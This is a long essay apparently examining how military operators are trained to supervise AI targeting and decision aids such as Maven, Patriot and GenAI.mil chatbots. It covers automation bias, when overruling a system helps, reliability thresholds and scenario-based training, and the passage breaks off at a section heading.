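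The 2024 figures are probably out of date. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says the system's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figures for different conditions. Newer public figures of this kind are hard to find. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a March 2026 interview, Bateman and Manson discuss how little the public knows about AI's performance in battle, and Manson calls for concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not. Operators may have access to classified figures, but the public cannot check whether they do.

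### From test results to the classroom

Before an operator can learn that a system does badly in snow, testers have to try it in snow, the developer or test agency has to share the result, and somebody has to build a lesson around it. Hawley and colleagues want testers to push systems until they fail and find out why. They also want commanders and operators to hear the results, and crews to train in situations that expose the faults, though they admit that all of this is a "tall order".

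The tests are often inadequate. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Suitable data are also scarce because, as the Defense One article points out, Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians. Jatho and Kroll criticise an Army general's suggestion that software could beat the 90% score a gunner might need on vehicle flash cards. Flash cards do not include rain on the lens or an enemy trying to deceive the gunner. Jatho and Kroll also want testers to measure the operator and the machine together, because a good software score does not show how well the two will perform as a pair.

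A good test achieves little if nobody acts on the results, as happened with Patriot's operational tests before 2003. Developers may also have reasons to avoid creating a new course. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing had moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew. Selling it as a new type would have required much more pilot training, so Boeing added software to make it fly like the older model. In two crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused this software to push the aircraft into repeated dives, killing everyone on board. A defence contractor that has promised a system needing little training could also be tempted to avoid creating a new course.

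Updates can also make operators' training out of date. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks, and Manson describes how the Americans gathered new images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Anything an analyst had learned about the old version might then have been wrong. Retraining that improves results in snow can make them worse elsewhere, so operators need new performance figures for each condition, not just an assurance that the software is better.

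Commanders can make operators easier to teach by limiting what a system does. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues for narrow uses in which operators have a good intuition of what the results should look like. Operators can then notice a bad result without knowing what caused it. But the Air Force gives up the complex uses in which a person would most want help.

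### What current courses teach

The largest American effort to teach military staff about AI accompanies GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives them access to commercial chatbots. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Most users do tasks such as research and drafting documents rather than supervising weapons, but they too need to know when a chatbot is likely to be wrong.

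The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced free training to "build confidence in using AI". That is an odd goal, because the training ought to make some users more cautious. The department also said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning false statements that a chatbot makes up. Users cannot tell from this claim how many false statements remain or which tasks produce them.

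Some GenAI.mil users apparently got no training or guidance at first, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, which cites what users told DefenseScoop. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found mixed reactions and many questions a little over a week after the launch. An article from Joint Base San Antonio points readers to an online course and notes that the chatbot reminds users to double-check everything. That advice is sound but not very useful, because someone who checked everything would save little time. The same article quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling all staff to start using the tool immediately.

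Some courses go further. *AI Fluency*, a course for Marines, teaches them to manage a chatbot as they would manage people, by breaking up the work, knowing what a good result looks like and verifying quality. NGAUS's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* describes an "AI 101" course that Colonel Kelly Ihme has taught to National Guard units, with the message "trust but verify". These habits are sensible, but a Marine who knows little about a subject will struggle to recognise a good answer, and the advice to verify does not tell him what to check first. The problem grew in August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), because what a user has learned about one model's mistakes may not apply to another's.

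The Pentagon is still deciding what all its personnel should know about AI. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on requirements that a senior training official called "very basic". Much less is public about what Maven's operators learn about the system's limits. The same is true of British and NATO courses, although NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025.

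### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that operators get to know a system much more closely. He compares someone using an opaque AI system to the handler of a combat dog, who cannot see why the dog acts as it does but has worked with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. In his view, this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation.

Wood would therefore involve operators while developers are still training the AI. Operators would learn what data it receives, watch it make mistakes, see how developers correct them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether conditions were safe enough to use it. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. This would avoid some of the problems with relaying test results to operators, because an analyst who had watched a classifier fail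 in snow would already know about that weakness.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is imperfect. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system may fail because of a programming error, electronic attack or poisoned data, so a handler has to look for different warning signs. Networked systems can also spread one mistake across many weapons. Handlers may become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests that handlers train with the AI program and load it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that they keep the program even if the vehicle is lost.

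Familiarity may also increase trust without making it better calibrated. Wood says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do. He accepts that handlers would also need some technical knowledge. Operators' "gut feeling" about a classifier is useful only if they regularly find out whether its labels were right, and in war they may never find out.

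The proposal would be hard to apply to software with many users. CSIS estimates that Maven Smart System has roughly 80,000, who could not all take part in its development, and retraining the system overnight would leave them with one that behaves slightly differently. Instructors could attend the tests and build lessons from the failures they saw, but most operators would then learn how the system behaves second-hand. Wood offers the idea as a sketch, and nobody has yet shown that handlers would supervise AI better than operators who had taken a good conventional course.

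### Can the system explain itself?

The software could also teach operators as they work. Developers of "explainable AI" try to build systems that show what led to their output, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a label. If a system labeled a vehicle "tank" but highlighted tracks in the snow instead of the vehicle, an operator would have good reason to doubt the label. Seeing many such cases might also improve the operator's mental model of the system.

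An operator has to know enough to judge a system's explanations. Wood argues that explanations can be as opaque as the system they describe, and that wrong ones may damage trust more than having none. He thinks they could help an operator who already knows the system well, but could also create a false sense of security and dull the operator's intuition. He wants experiments with real teams to settle whether explanations help.

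A confidence score, the simplest kind of explanation, would have made things worse in the Air Force test, because the operator would have seen 90% beside labels that were mostly wrong. Explanations that cite a lot of evidence carry a similar risk. Jatho and Kroll warn that when a system uses more data than a person can take in, the operator may feel unable to justify disagreeing with it. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and few operators would feel able to contradict a recommendation that cited dozens of them.

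A more useful message would warn operators that the scene is unlike the training data. Developers can build such warnings, but they will miss some unfamiliar scenes. Testers would have to measure how often and in what conditions that happens, and instructors would have to teach operators that a label can be wrong even when no warning appears.

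## Teaching operators when to accept and when to overrule the system

An operator who knows a system's limits still has to decide whether to accept each output. Overruling the system corrects a mistake if the output was wrong and creates one if it was right. Training therefore has to help operators catch more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Instructors need to measure both, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every wrong output but also reject every right one. They can do this in exercises where they know the correct answers.

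### When overruling does more harm than good

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no identifications, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, and gets 90% of them right. An operator who accepts every output ends up with 100 errors. A more sceptical operator overrules 60 of the 100 wrong outputs, but also 10% of the 900 right ones. He lets 40 errors through and adds 90, for a total of 130. Although he corrected most of the system's mistakes, his unit would have made 30 fewer errors if he had accepted everything.

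In a yes-or-no task, each wrong output caught removes one error and each right output rejected adds one. Supervision therefore reduces errors only if the operator rejects fewer right outputs than he catches wrong ones. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs he catches, and *r* the share of right outputs he rejects, supervision helps when

*p* × *r* < (1 − *p*) × *c*

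As a system improves, its operator has to become more discriminating to add anything. If the system is right 90% of the time, the share of right outputs the operator rejects must be less than one-ninth of the share of wrong outputs he catches. An operator who catches 60% of the wrong outputs must therefore reject fewer than 6.7% of the right ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, it makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 outputs, and an operator who catches six of them can reject at most five of the 990 right outputs and still be useful.

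The condition is stricter if there are more than two possible answers, because an operator who correctly rejects the label "tank" may still call a tractor a truck. The calculation also leaves out the time spent checking.

People sometimes make a good system worse. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people working with an automated aid under time pressure did worse than the aid would have done alone.

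An instructor needs many wrong outputs to measure *c* and *r* for one operator. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* describes a laboratory task in which people chose which enemy target to engage. Each person saw 200 recommendations, of which 40 were wrong. Forty errors are enough to distinguish someone who catches half of them from someone who catches nearly all. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, it would take 4,000 recommendations to produce 40 errors. A practical test therefore needs a higher error rate than the operator will meet on duty, which could make him too suspicious of the system unless someone tells him about the difference.

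### When a wrongful strike counts for more

A simple count of errors treats a strike on the wrong vehicle as no worse than a missed target. Suppose that a wrongful strike counts ten times as much, and that 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are real targets and the rest are harmless. The system misses 50 of the targets and labels 50 of the harmless vehicles as targets. The table compares four ways of supervising it, assuming that every vehicle finally labelled a target is attacked. The operators in the second and third rows catch 60% of the wrong outputs they review and reject 10% of the right ones.

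| What the operator does | Wrongful strikes | Missed targets | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| Overrules in both directions | 65 | 65 | 130 | 715 |
| Only cancels strikes | 20 | 95 | 115 | 295 |
| Cancels every strike | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The operator who only cancels strikes makes more errors than one who accepts everything, but does about half the harm. Cancelling strikes is worthwhile as long as he rejects fewer than ten correct "target" labels for each false one he catches. Changing "not a target" to "target" is worthwhile only if he finds more than ten missed targets for each harmless vehicle he wrongly adds. The operator in the second row does the most harm because he overrules both labels equally readily.

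The same weights give a rule for a single decision. If *w* is the operator's estimate of the chance that a "target" label is wrong, approving the strike has an expected loss of 10 × *w*, and cancelling it has an expected loss of 1 − *w*. The operator should therefore cancel if *w* is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. To order a strike on something the system has labelled harmless, the operator should be at least 91% sure that the label is wrong.

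In this example, 10% of the "target" labels are wrong, so the label alone does not justify a strike. Even an operator who cancels everything does slightly better than one who approves everything. Operators need further evidence before approving, and a course can teach them what to look for.

The weight of ten is only an example, and a commander would have to set the real one. A crew under missile attack might reasonably reverse it, since a missed missile could kill them. Operators may also apply their own weights. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. On Patriot, this bias could make an operator too reluctant to fire in semi-automatic mode and too willing to let the system fire in automatic mode, where it launches unless the operator intervenes.

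### Who changes their mind on a machine's advice

The largest experiment on military-style identification, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 members of the general public, all adults, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The source was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether each suggestion was right.

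People with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a combined score for AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

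If learning about AI changes a person's trust along the curve Horowitz and Kahn found, a short introductory course could make some operators too trusting. But they compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

The curve also mixes good decisions with bad ones, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Many participants had good reason to reconsider, since the average score was 2.65 out of five in the practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got none right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

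A further analysis found that, among people who had done poorly in practice, about half the changes made by those with the least AI background were correct, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI goes with good judgement, though it too compares different people.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered only AI advice given in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a visual guide.

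Across all the analysed trials, including those where the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested sources would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment those sources were no more accurate than the others, so it did not help the cadets choose correctly.

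An instructor might also welcome the cadets' mixed attitudes to AI. They were both more excited about it and more worried about its dangers than the public was. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

None of this establishes that West Point's training caused the difference. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy selects its students. The cadets were already better at the task before they received any advice, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also all attended an American academy, while the members of the public came from nine countries.

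The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge, but attitudes to machine advice might still have changed.

Neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice, which is awkward for anyone designing a course. If the academy's teaching about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI would probably have made fewer of these errors. Something else about cadets may matter, such as military discipline, general training in decisions, or how seriously they took the survey. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

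It also covers only errors of commission. Participants always had to give an answer, so they could not miss a threat because an alarm failed to sound.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Kahn and colleagues also expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public, but found no real difference. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the analysed trials and the public in 45.1%.

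These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The 702 members of the public made 3,510 identifications in the easier rounds, and an AI advised them on about 45% of these, or roughly 1,580. The analysis includes 1,592 trials, so it seems to cover nearly every trial with AI advice, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Someone who already agreed with correct advice had no reason to change their answer, but the analysis would apparently count them as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

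The same problem makes the cadets' result on wrong advice more impressive. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If the cadets were still more accurate than the public after practice, they were misled less often despite having more chances to be misled.

The aversion figures have another weakness. About half of the advice was wrong, so following it blindly would have been no better than tossing a coin, and an operator could reasonably ignore it. To measure aversion properly, an experimenter would have to use an aid that is clearly better than the operator and count only the cases in which the two disagree.

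Other research gives stronger reasons to expect aversion to automation. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which people underestimated imperfect aids, possibly because they expected automation to be perfect and each error shocked them. People also tend to overestimate themselves, especially on tasks that look easy. They are more likely to disregard advice when they trust themselves more than the aid, particularly in familiar situations. Experienced analysts doing routine work might therefore be the most likely to reject good advice.

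Telling operators how accurate a system is may not solve this. In a simulated warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues describe, three groups heard that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for all of them. After using it, the people who had heard the correct figure underestimated the aid, while those who had heard 90% gave more accurate estimates. This suggests that trainees should tally an aid's successes and failures as they practise, because they remember the failures better. Exaggerating the aid's reliability would be a poor solution, because soldiers would lose trust in their instructors once they found out.

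An accurate estimate of an aid's overall reliability has limited value. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Merritt and others found no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates as the aid's reliability changed were better at spotting its failures.

### Suspicion and discernment

A course can make operators more suspicious of the system without making them better at telling its correct outputs from its wrong ones. They will then catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct outputs, and may make more errors overall than before.

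*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment on decision-support software. When the software displayed low confidence in its advice, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the right advice, so the display had no net effect on performance. When the software showed more of the reasoning behind its advice, people used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and found the work less demanding. The explanations helped them judge each recommendation, whereas the confidence display mostly changed how cautious they were.

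This result partly answers Wood's question about whether explanations help, at least for people in a laboratory. It also suggests that a lesson on overruling should cover what operators need to check, since a general warning changes only how cautious they are.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

In some of the clearest experiments on training against automation bias, psychologists in Berlin compared trainees who had only been warned that an automated aid could fail with trainees who had also experienced it failing. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but had to click on each one to see it, so the researchers could record what each person had looked at before accepting the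 advice.

In an early experiment from this group, trainees who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning. But they did not monitor the system any more closely while the aid reported no fault.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The two groups did about equally well at the next missed alarm, because the first had taught the students who had only been warned what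 the others had learned in training.

The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who caught the error had checked about 89% of the relevant readings throughout the test, compared with 49% for those who missed it. In a later experiment with 45 people, those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were also very likely to accept its wrong diagnoses a week after training.

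For a Patriot crew, this would mean that practising with missiles the computer failed to detect might do nothing to prepare them for aircraft it labelled as missiles. Trainees need to experience each main kind of failure, because experiencing one kind may not make them alert to the others.

*Misuse of automation* describes a larger experiment that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran in 2010. They trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and admitted only those who passed a test. They then introduced the aid and told everyone to check its diagnoses. The aid gave half the students, chosen at random, a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Of the students who had not experienced the earlier failure, 20.4% followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

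That is a large effect for one bad diagnosis, though it rests on nine people in one group and two in the other. Trust also recovered slowly after the early failure and never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Whether the aid had since been right five times or twenty made no significant difference.

Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, even though five of them had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. Most of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A supervisor who watched only their clicks would have thought they had checked properly, so an instructor has to ask trainees what they saw and what it implied.

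Reichenbach, Bahner and their colleagues measured how much people checked and whether they noticed failures. They did not use the rejection of right diagnoses as a measure of success, so their results don't show how many errors training might add by making operators reject right outputs. If training cut the share of wrong outputs that operators follow from 20.4% to 4.5%, it would prevent about 16 errors in every 1,000 identifications with the 90%-accurate system in the earlier example. But if the same training made operators reject just 2% more of the 900 right outputs, it would add 18 errors, for a net increase of about two. Wrongful rejections may be rare in an experiment where people can verify the answer and have time to do so, but a crew with a minute to decide would probably make more of them.

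*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with his experiments if "prevented" means eliminated entirely, since some people still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. But showing operators the aid's failures in training may still reduce the bias, and a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would matter a great deal to people who could be hit by a mistaken shot.

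The evidence also comes from conditions unlike war. The participants were students in a laboratory who were in no danger and had far more time than an air-defence crew. Public experiments that randomly assign soldiers to different kinds of training on machine advice are hard to find. The West Point study did not assign its military participants to different training, and the Berlin experiments had no military participants. An army could run such an experiment by giving a random half of an incoming class an extra hour of practice with wrong recommendations, then testing everyone on both kinds of error.

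### When an aid is too unreliable to use

Training operators to catch errors makes sense only if the system is worth consulting. Hawley and colleagues cite a reliability threshold below which people do better without an aid. This threshold is often given as 70% to 75%, and it comes mainly from the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues.

A bad aid can do harm even though people could ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they do this to save mental effort for other tasks.

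The 70% figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which combined 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt performance, then plotted the scores against the aid's reliability. The fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

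Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) checked this in *Separation Management* for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more controllers. They used the size of each effect instead of just its statistical significance, and dropped studies without a proper comparison. Their line crossed at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

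The threshold also rests on very few studies. Only two of the twelve that Rein and colleagues analysed found that an aid made performance worse, and no threshold could have been calculated without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Aids of similar reliability had opposite effects in different tasks. People did much better in one visual search task with an aid that was right 67% of the time, but much worse in a flight simulation with an aid that was right 60% of the time and gave many false alarms. In the one study of combat identification, students did significantly better with an aid that was 88% reliable, while the benefit of a 75% reliable one could have been due to chance.

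The kind of error a system makes matters as well as how often it errs. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a simulated aircraft while an alert warned them of possible collisions. The alert was right 75% of the time in both experiments. In the first, it missed as many conflicts as it falsely reported, and in the second, it gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots were less ready to act on the alert in the second experiment, but they detected conflicts more accurately and steered better.

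That figure also depends on what the testers count. Rein and colleagues found that the aviation software passed the 65% mark if testers gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and failed if they gave it none. A targeting program that scans mostly empty desert could score above 99% in the same way, even if most of the objects it called tanks were rocks. Rein and colleagues suggest also looking at the share of alerts that are real, which is closer to what an operator needs to know before approving a strike.

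No fixed threshold can apply to every crew, because the right one depends on how accurate the crew is without the aid. A soldier with the 84% accuracy reported in 2024 would have done much worse by accepting every label from Maven, which was right about 60% of the time. Accepting every label from an 80% accurate version would also have lowered that soldier's accuracy, even though the system would have passed Wickens's threshold. Yet even the 60% version might have helped a soldier who used it only as a prompt to look again at places he had skipped.

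A unit can find out whether the system helps its own operators by testing them on the same images with and without it. If they do worse with the system and more training does not help, the commander should switch it off for that task, because people tend to keep using a bad aid as long as it is available.

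## Building skill through scenarios, feedback and crew practice

Operators learn to judge a machine's output by doing it many times and finding out each time whether they were right. Hawley and colleagues use the Defense Science Board's description of training as relevant practice with feedback, and point out that a simulator provides neither by itself. Someone first has to decide what crews should practise and what an instructor should tell them afterwards. In air-battle training "the scenario is the curriculum", because the events on the screen determine which skills a crew uses.

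### One exercise from analysis to debrief

Hawley and colleagues recommend building scenarios in a cycle they adapted from work by Navy training researchers. An invented exercise illustrates the steps. The trainees are an officer and an assistant who supervise a semi-automatic air-defence system.

The cycle starts with a job and task analysis, a study of what people in the job do and decide. Analysts watch experienced crews and find that a critical moment comes when the computer changes a track's identity from "unknown" to "hostile" and the crew has to judge whether the evidence supports the new label. The analysts break this task down until they reach things the trainees can already do. This gives them a list of skills: reading a track's speed and height, sending an identification query and interpreting a lack of reply, reaching headquarters on a backup radio, and reporting findings to the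 other crew member.

Course designers turn these skills into an objective. With the main data link down, the crew must recognise a false "hostile" label within 60 seconds and still engage a real threat.

Next, the designers script events that make the crew use the skills. The crew handles ordinary traffic for twelve minutes, and then the data link fails. Two minutes later, a cargo aircraft with engine trouble leaves its air route and descends towards the battery. Its transponder is not transmitting, and the computer labels it a hostile cruise missile, although it is flying at about half a cruise missile's speed. An instructor playing the battalion officer knows about the emergency but mentions it only if the crew calls on the backup radio. Meanwhile, a real cruise missile approaches from another direction, so a crew that refuses to fire at anything will also fail.

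The designers also need performance measures, which describe behaviour clearly enough for an evaluator to judge whether it happened. Here, the evaluator checks whether the crew compared the track's speed with a missile's, called battalion, and said aloud that the label might be wrong. The standard, or passing mark, is that the crew does all three within 60 seconds, holds fire on the cargo aircraft, and engages the missile in time.

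Suppose the crew shoots down the cargo aircraft and the instructor has to find out why. The recording shows that the assistant opened the speed readout. When the instructor asks her about it, she says the track seemed too slow for a missile, but she assumed the officer had noticed. The officer was trying to restore the data link. This crew needs to practise speaking up and dividing the work, and another lesson on missile speeds would not help.

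A crew could also pass by accident, for example by holding fire because the officer was too busy to see the label. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. They write that evaluations frequently use outcomes, such as whether a crew destroyed the incoming missile or avoided friendly fire, and they recommend adding standard measures of the underlying skills. Such measures may be hard to agree on, since the soldiers disagreed about whether evaluators observed situation awareness directly or could only infer it.

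The cycle ends with a debrief, which the Army calls an after-action review. Hawley and colleagues want the instructor to go well beyond a replay and explain why each decision was right or wrong, so that trainees correct the mental models behind their decisions. In this example, the instructor stops the recording at the moment the label changed, asks both trainees what they saw, and has them work out what the speed implied. The crew then immediately repeats those two minutes with a different aircraft and a different fault, because feedback works best when it is prompt and trainees can retry the part that went wrong.

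Hawley and colleagues estimate that trainees recognise a scenario and start to "game" it after about three uses with the same group, so a unit needs several scenarios for each skill.

### Eight common faults

Hawley and colleagues listed eight faults, or "training demons", that they had routinely seen in air-defence and other Army training. The most basic is an inadequate task analysis, which the Defense Science Board called the "original sin" of Army training. Designers who only updated a task list written for manual identification might never notice that a change of label was a critical moment. Courses built on a poor analysis often teach trainees about the job in a classroom instead of how to do it. Planners may also rely on an impressive simulator or game before working out what trainees should practise on it.

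Other faults arise once a course is running. Everyone trains at the same pace and finishes on the same day, whether or not they have reached the standard. The standards cover single tasks instead of the whole air battle. Units assume that any experienced soldier can teach, and instructors repeat whatever worked for them. Units also mistake free play for deliberate practice and give debriefs too little attention.

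The list records what three researchers observed. They did not measure how much harm each fault did, so an Army with limited money would have to judge which to fix first. The task analysis is a sensible place to start because the later steps depend on it.

### Deliberate practice and free play

Much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues watched resembled free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision or feedback. If the invented crew trained this way for an evening, it might shoot down the cargo aircraft, see a "hostile" track disappear and count that as a success, and each repetition would reinforce the mistake.

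Deliberate practice is structured practice of specific skills under a coach, with feedback and repetition. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues introduced the term in 1993 in a study of musicians. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) sets out four conditions for it. A qualified teacher trains the learner individually, and the learner understands the goal well enough to picture it. The teacher prescribes an activity that gives immediate feedback on each attempt, and the learner makes repeated, revised attempts that come closer to the goal.

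Ericsson and Harwell call practice "purposeful" when the learner designs it without an expert teacher. They call merely playing the game or doing the job "naïve practice", and free play in a simulator fits that description. Few military exercises would meet all four conditions for deliberate practice, since an instructor who coaches a whole crew is not giving individual lessons. Hawley and colleagues use "deliberate practice" more loosely, to mean long supervised practice with expert feedback. An air-defence instructor can still meet most of the strict conditions by giving each trainee a specific goal, quick feedback and another try.

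### How much practice explains

Psychologists disagree about how much deliberate practice matters. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between amount of practice and performance was 0.35, so practice accounted for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the differences in performance between people. The share was 26% in games and 21% in music but less than 1% in professions, although the last figure rests on only seven results from 321 people.

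Their comparison of predictable and unpredictable tasks is more relevant to air defence. Practice accounted for 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aviation emergency. Practice also accounted for more of the differences when people recalled it in interviews (20%) than when somebody logged it at the time (5%).

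Ericsson and Harwell object that Macnamara and colleagues counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, including competitions and general experience. When they kept only the results that met their own criteria, practice accounted for 29% of the differences in performance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. A later review by Ericsson's critics, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, accepts that practice is important but finds that it usually explains less than half of the differences. Ericsson's side replied in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* that two of the critics had co-written a chess study in which variables related to practice accounted for over half the differences in players' peak ratings.

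None of these percentages measures how much a course improves a crew. If every trainee practised for the same number of hours, hours would explain none of the differences between them, even if nobody could do the job without the course. The 4% figure therefore does not mean that training for emergencies is useless, but it is a reason for an army to look at what trainees did in the simulator instead of treating their hours there as proof of readiness.

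### What a practice curve leaves out

In many tasks, people speed up quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists describe this pattern with the power law of practice. If *T*(1) is the time a person takes on the first attempt, the time on attempt *n* is roughly

*T*(*n*) = *T*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* depends on the task and the person. Take a trainee who needs 60 seconds to check his first label, and let *b* be 0.3. He will need about 30 seconds on the 10th attempt, 15 on the 100th and 7.5 on the 1,000th. The first nine repetitions after the initial attempt save him 30 seconds, and the last 900 save only 7.5.

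The curve records only speed, so it doesn't show whether the trainee got down to 7.5 seconds by learning where to look or by no longer checking. To find out, an instructor has to record errors and checks as well as times.

A single curve also doesn't show the difference between common and rare cases. If 1% of those 1,000 labels were wrong, the trainee has dealt with only ten wrong ones. If he improves at the same rate on these, he still needs about 30 seconds to handle one properly, but he has become used to moving on after 7.5 seconds.

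The Army relied heavily on repetition when it trained soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to use the Atlas drone system at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, according to Clarksville Now (2026). Atlas combines a scout drone, which finds targets and sends live video to a handheld controller, with an autonomous attack drone. The soldiers had classroom lessons, practised with the equipment and planned one mission after another. "We want to make soldiers bored," said Blaine Tirendi of the manufacturer, Aevex, explaining that he meant repetition. On the sixth day, a staff sergeant rated his own proficiency at eight or nine out of ten.

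He may well have been right about the controls, since people improve fastest in the first days. His rating is weaker evidence of skill at supervising an attack drone, because he was judging himself before the course's final test, a live-fire exercise on 18 April. Planning different missions is better practice than repeating one, but a soldier can plan fifty without ever seeing the drone choose the wrong target. Aevex's engineers were also changing the system during the course in response to the soldiers' comments, so some of what the soldiers had practised may soon have been out of date.

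### Why instructors have to plant failures

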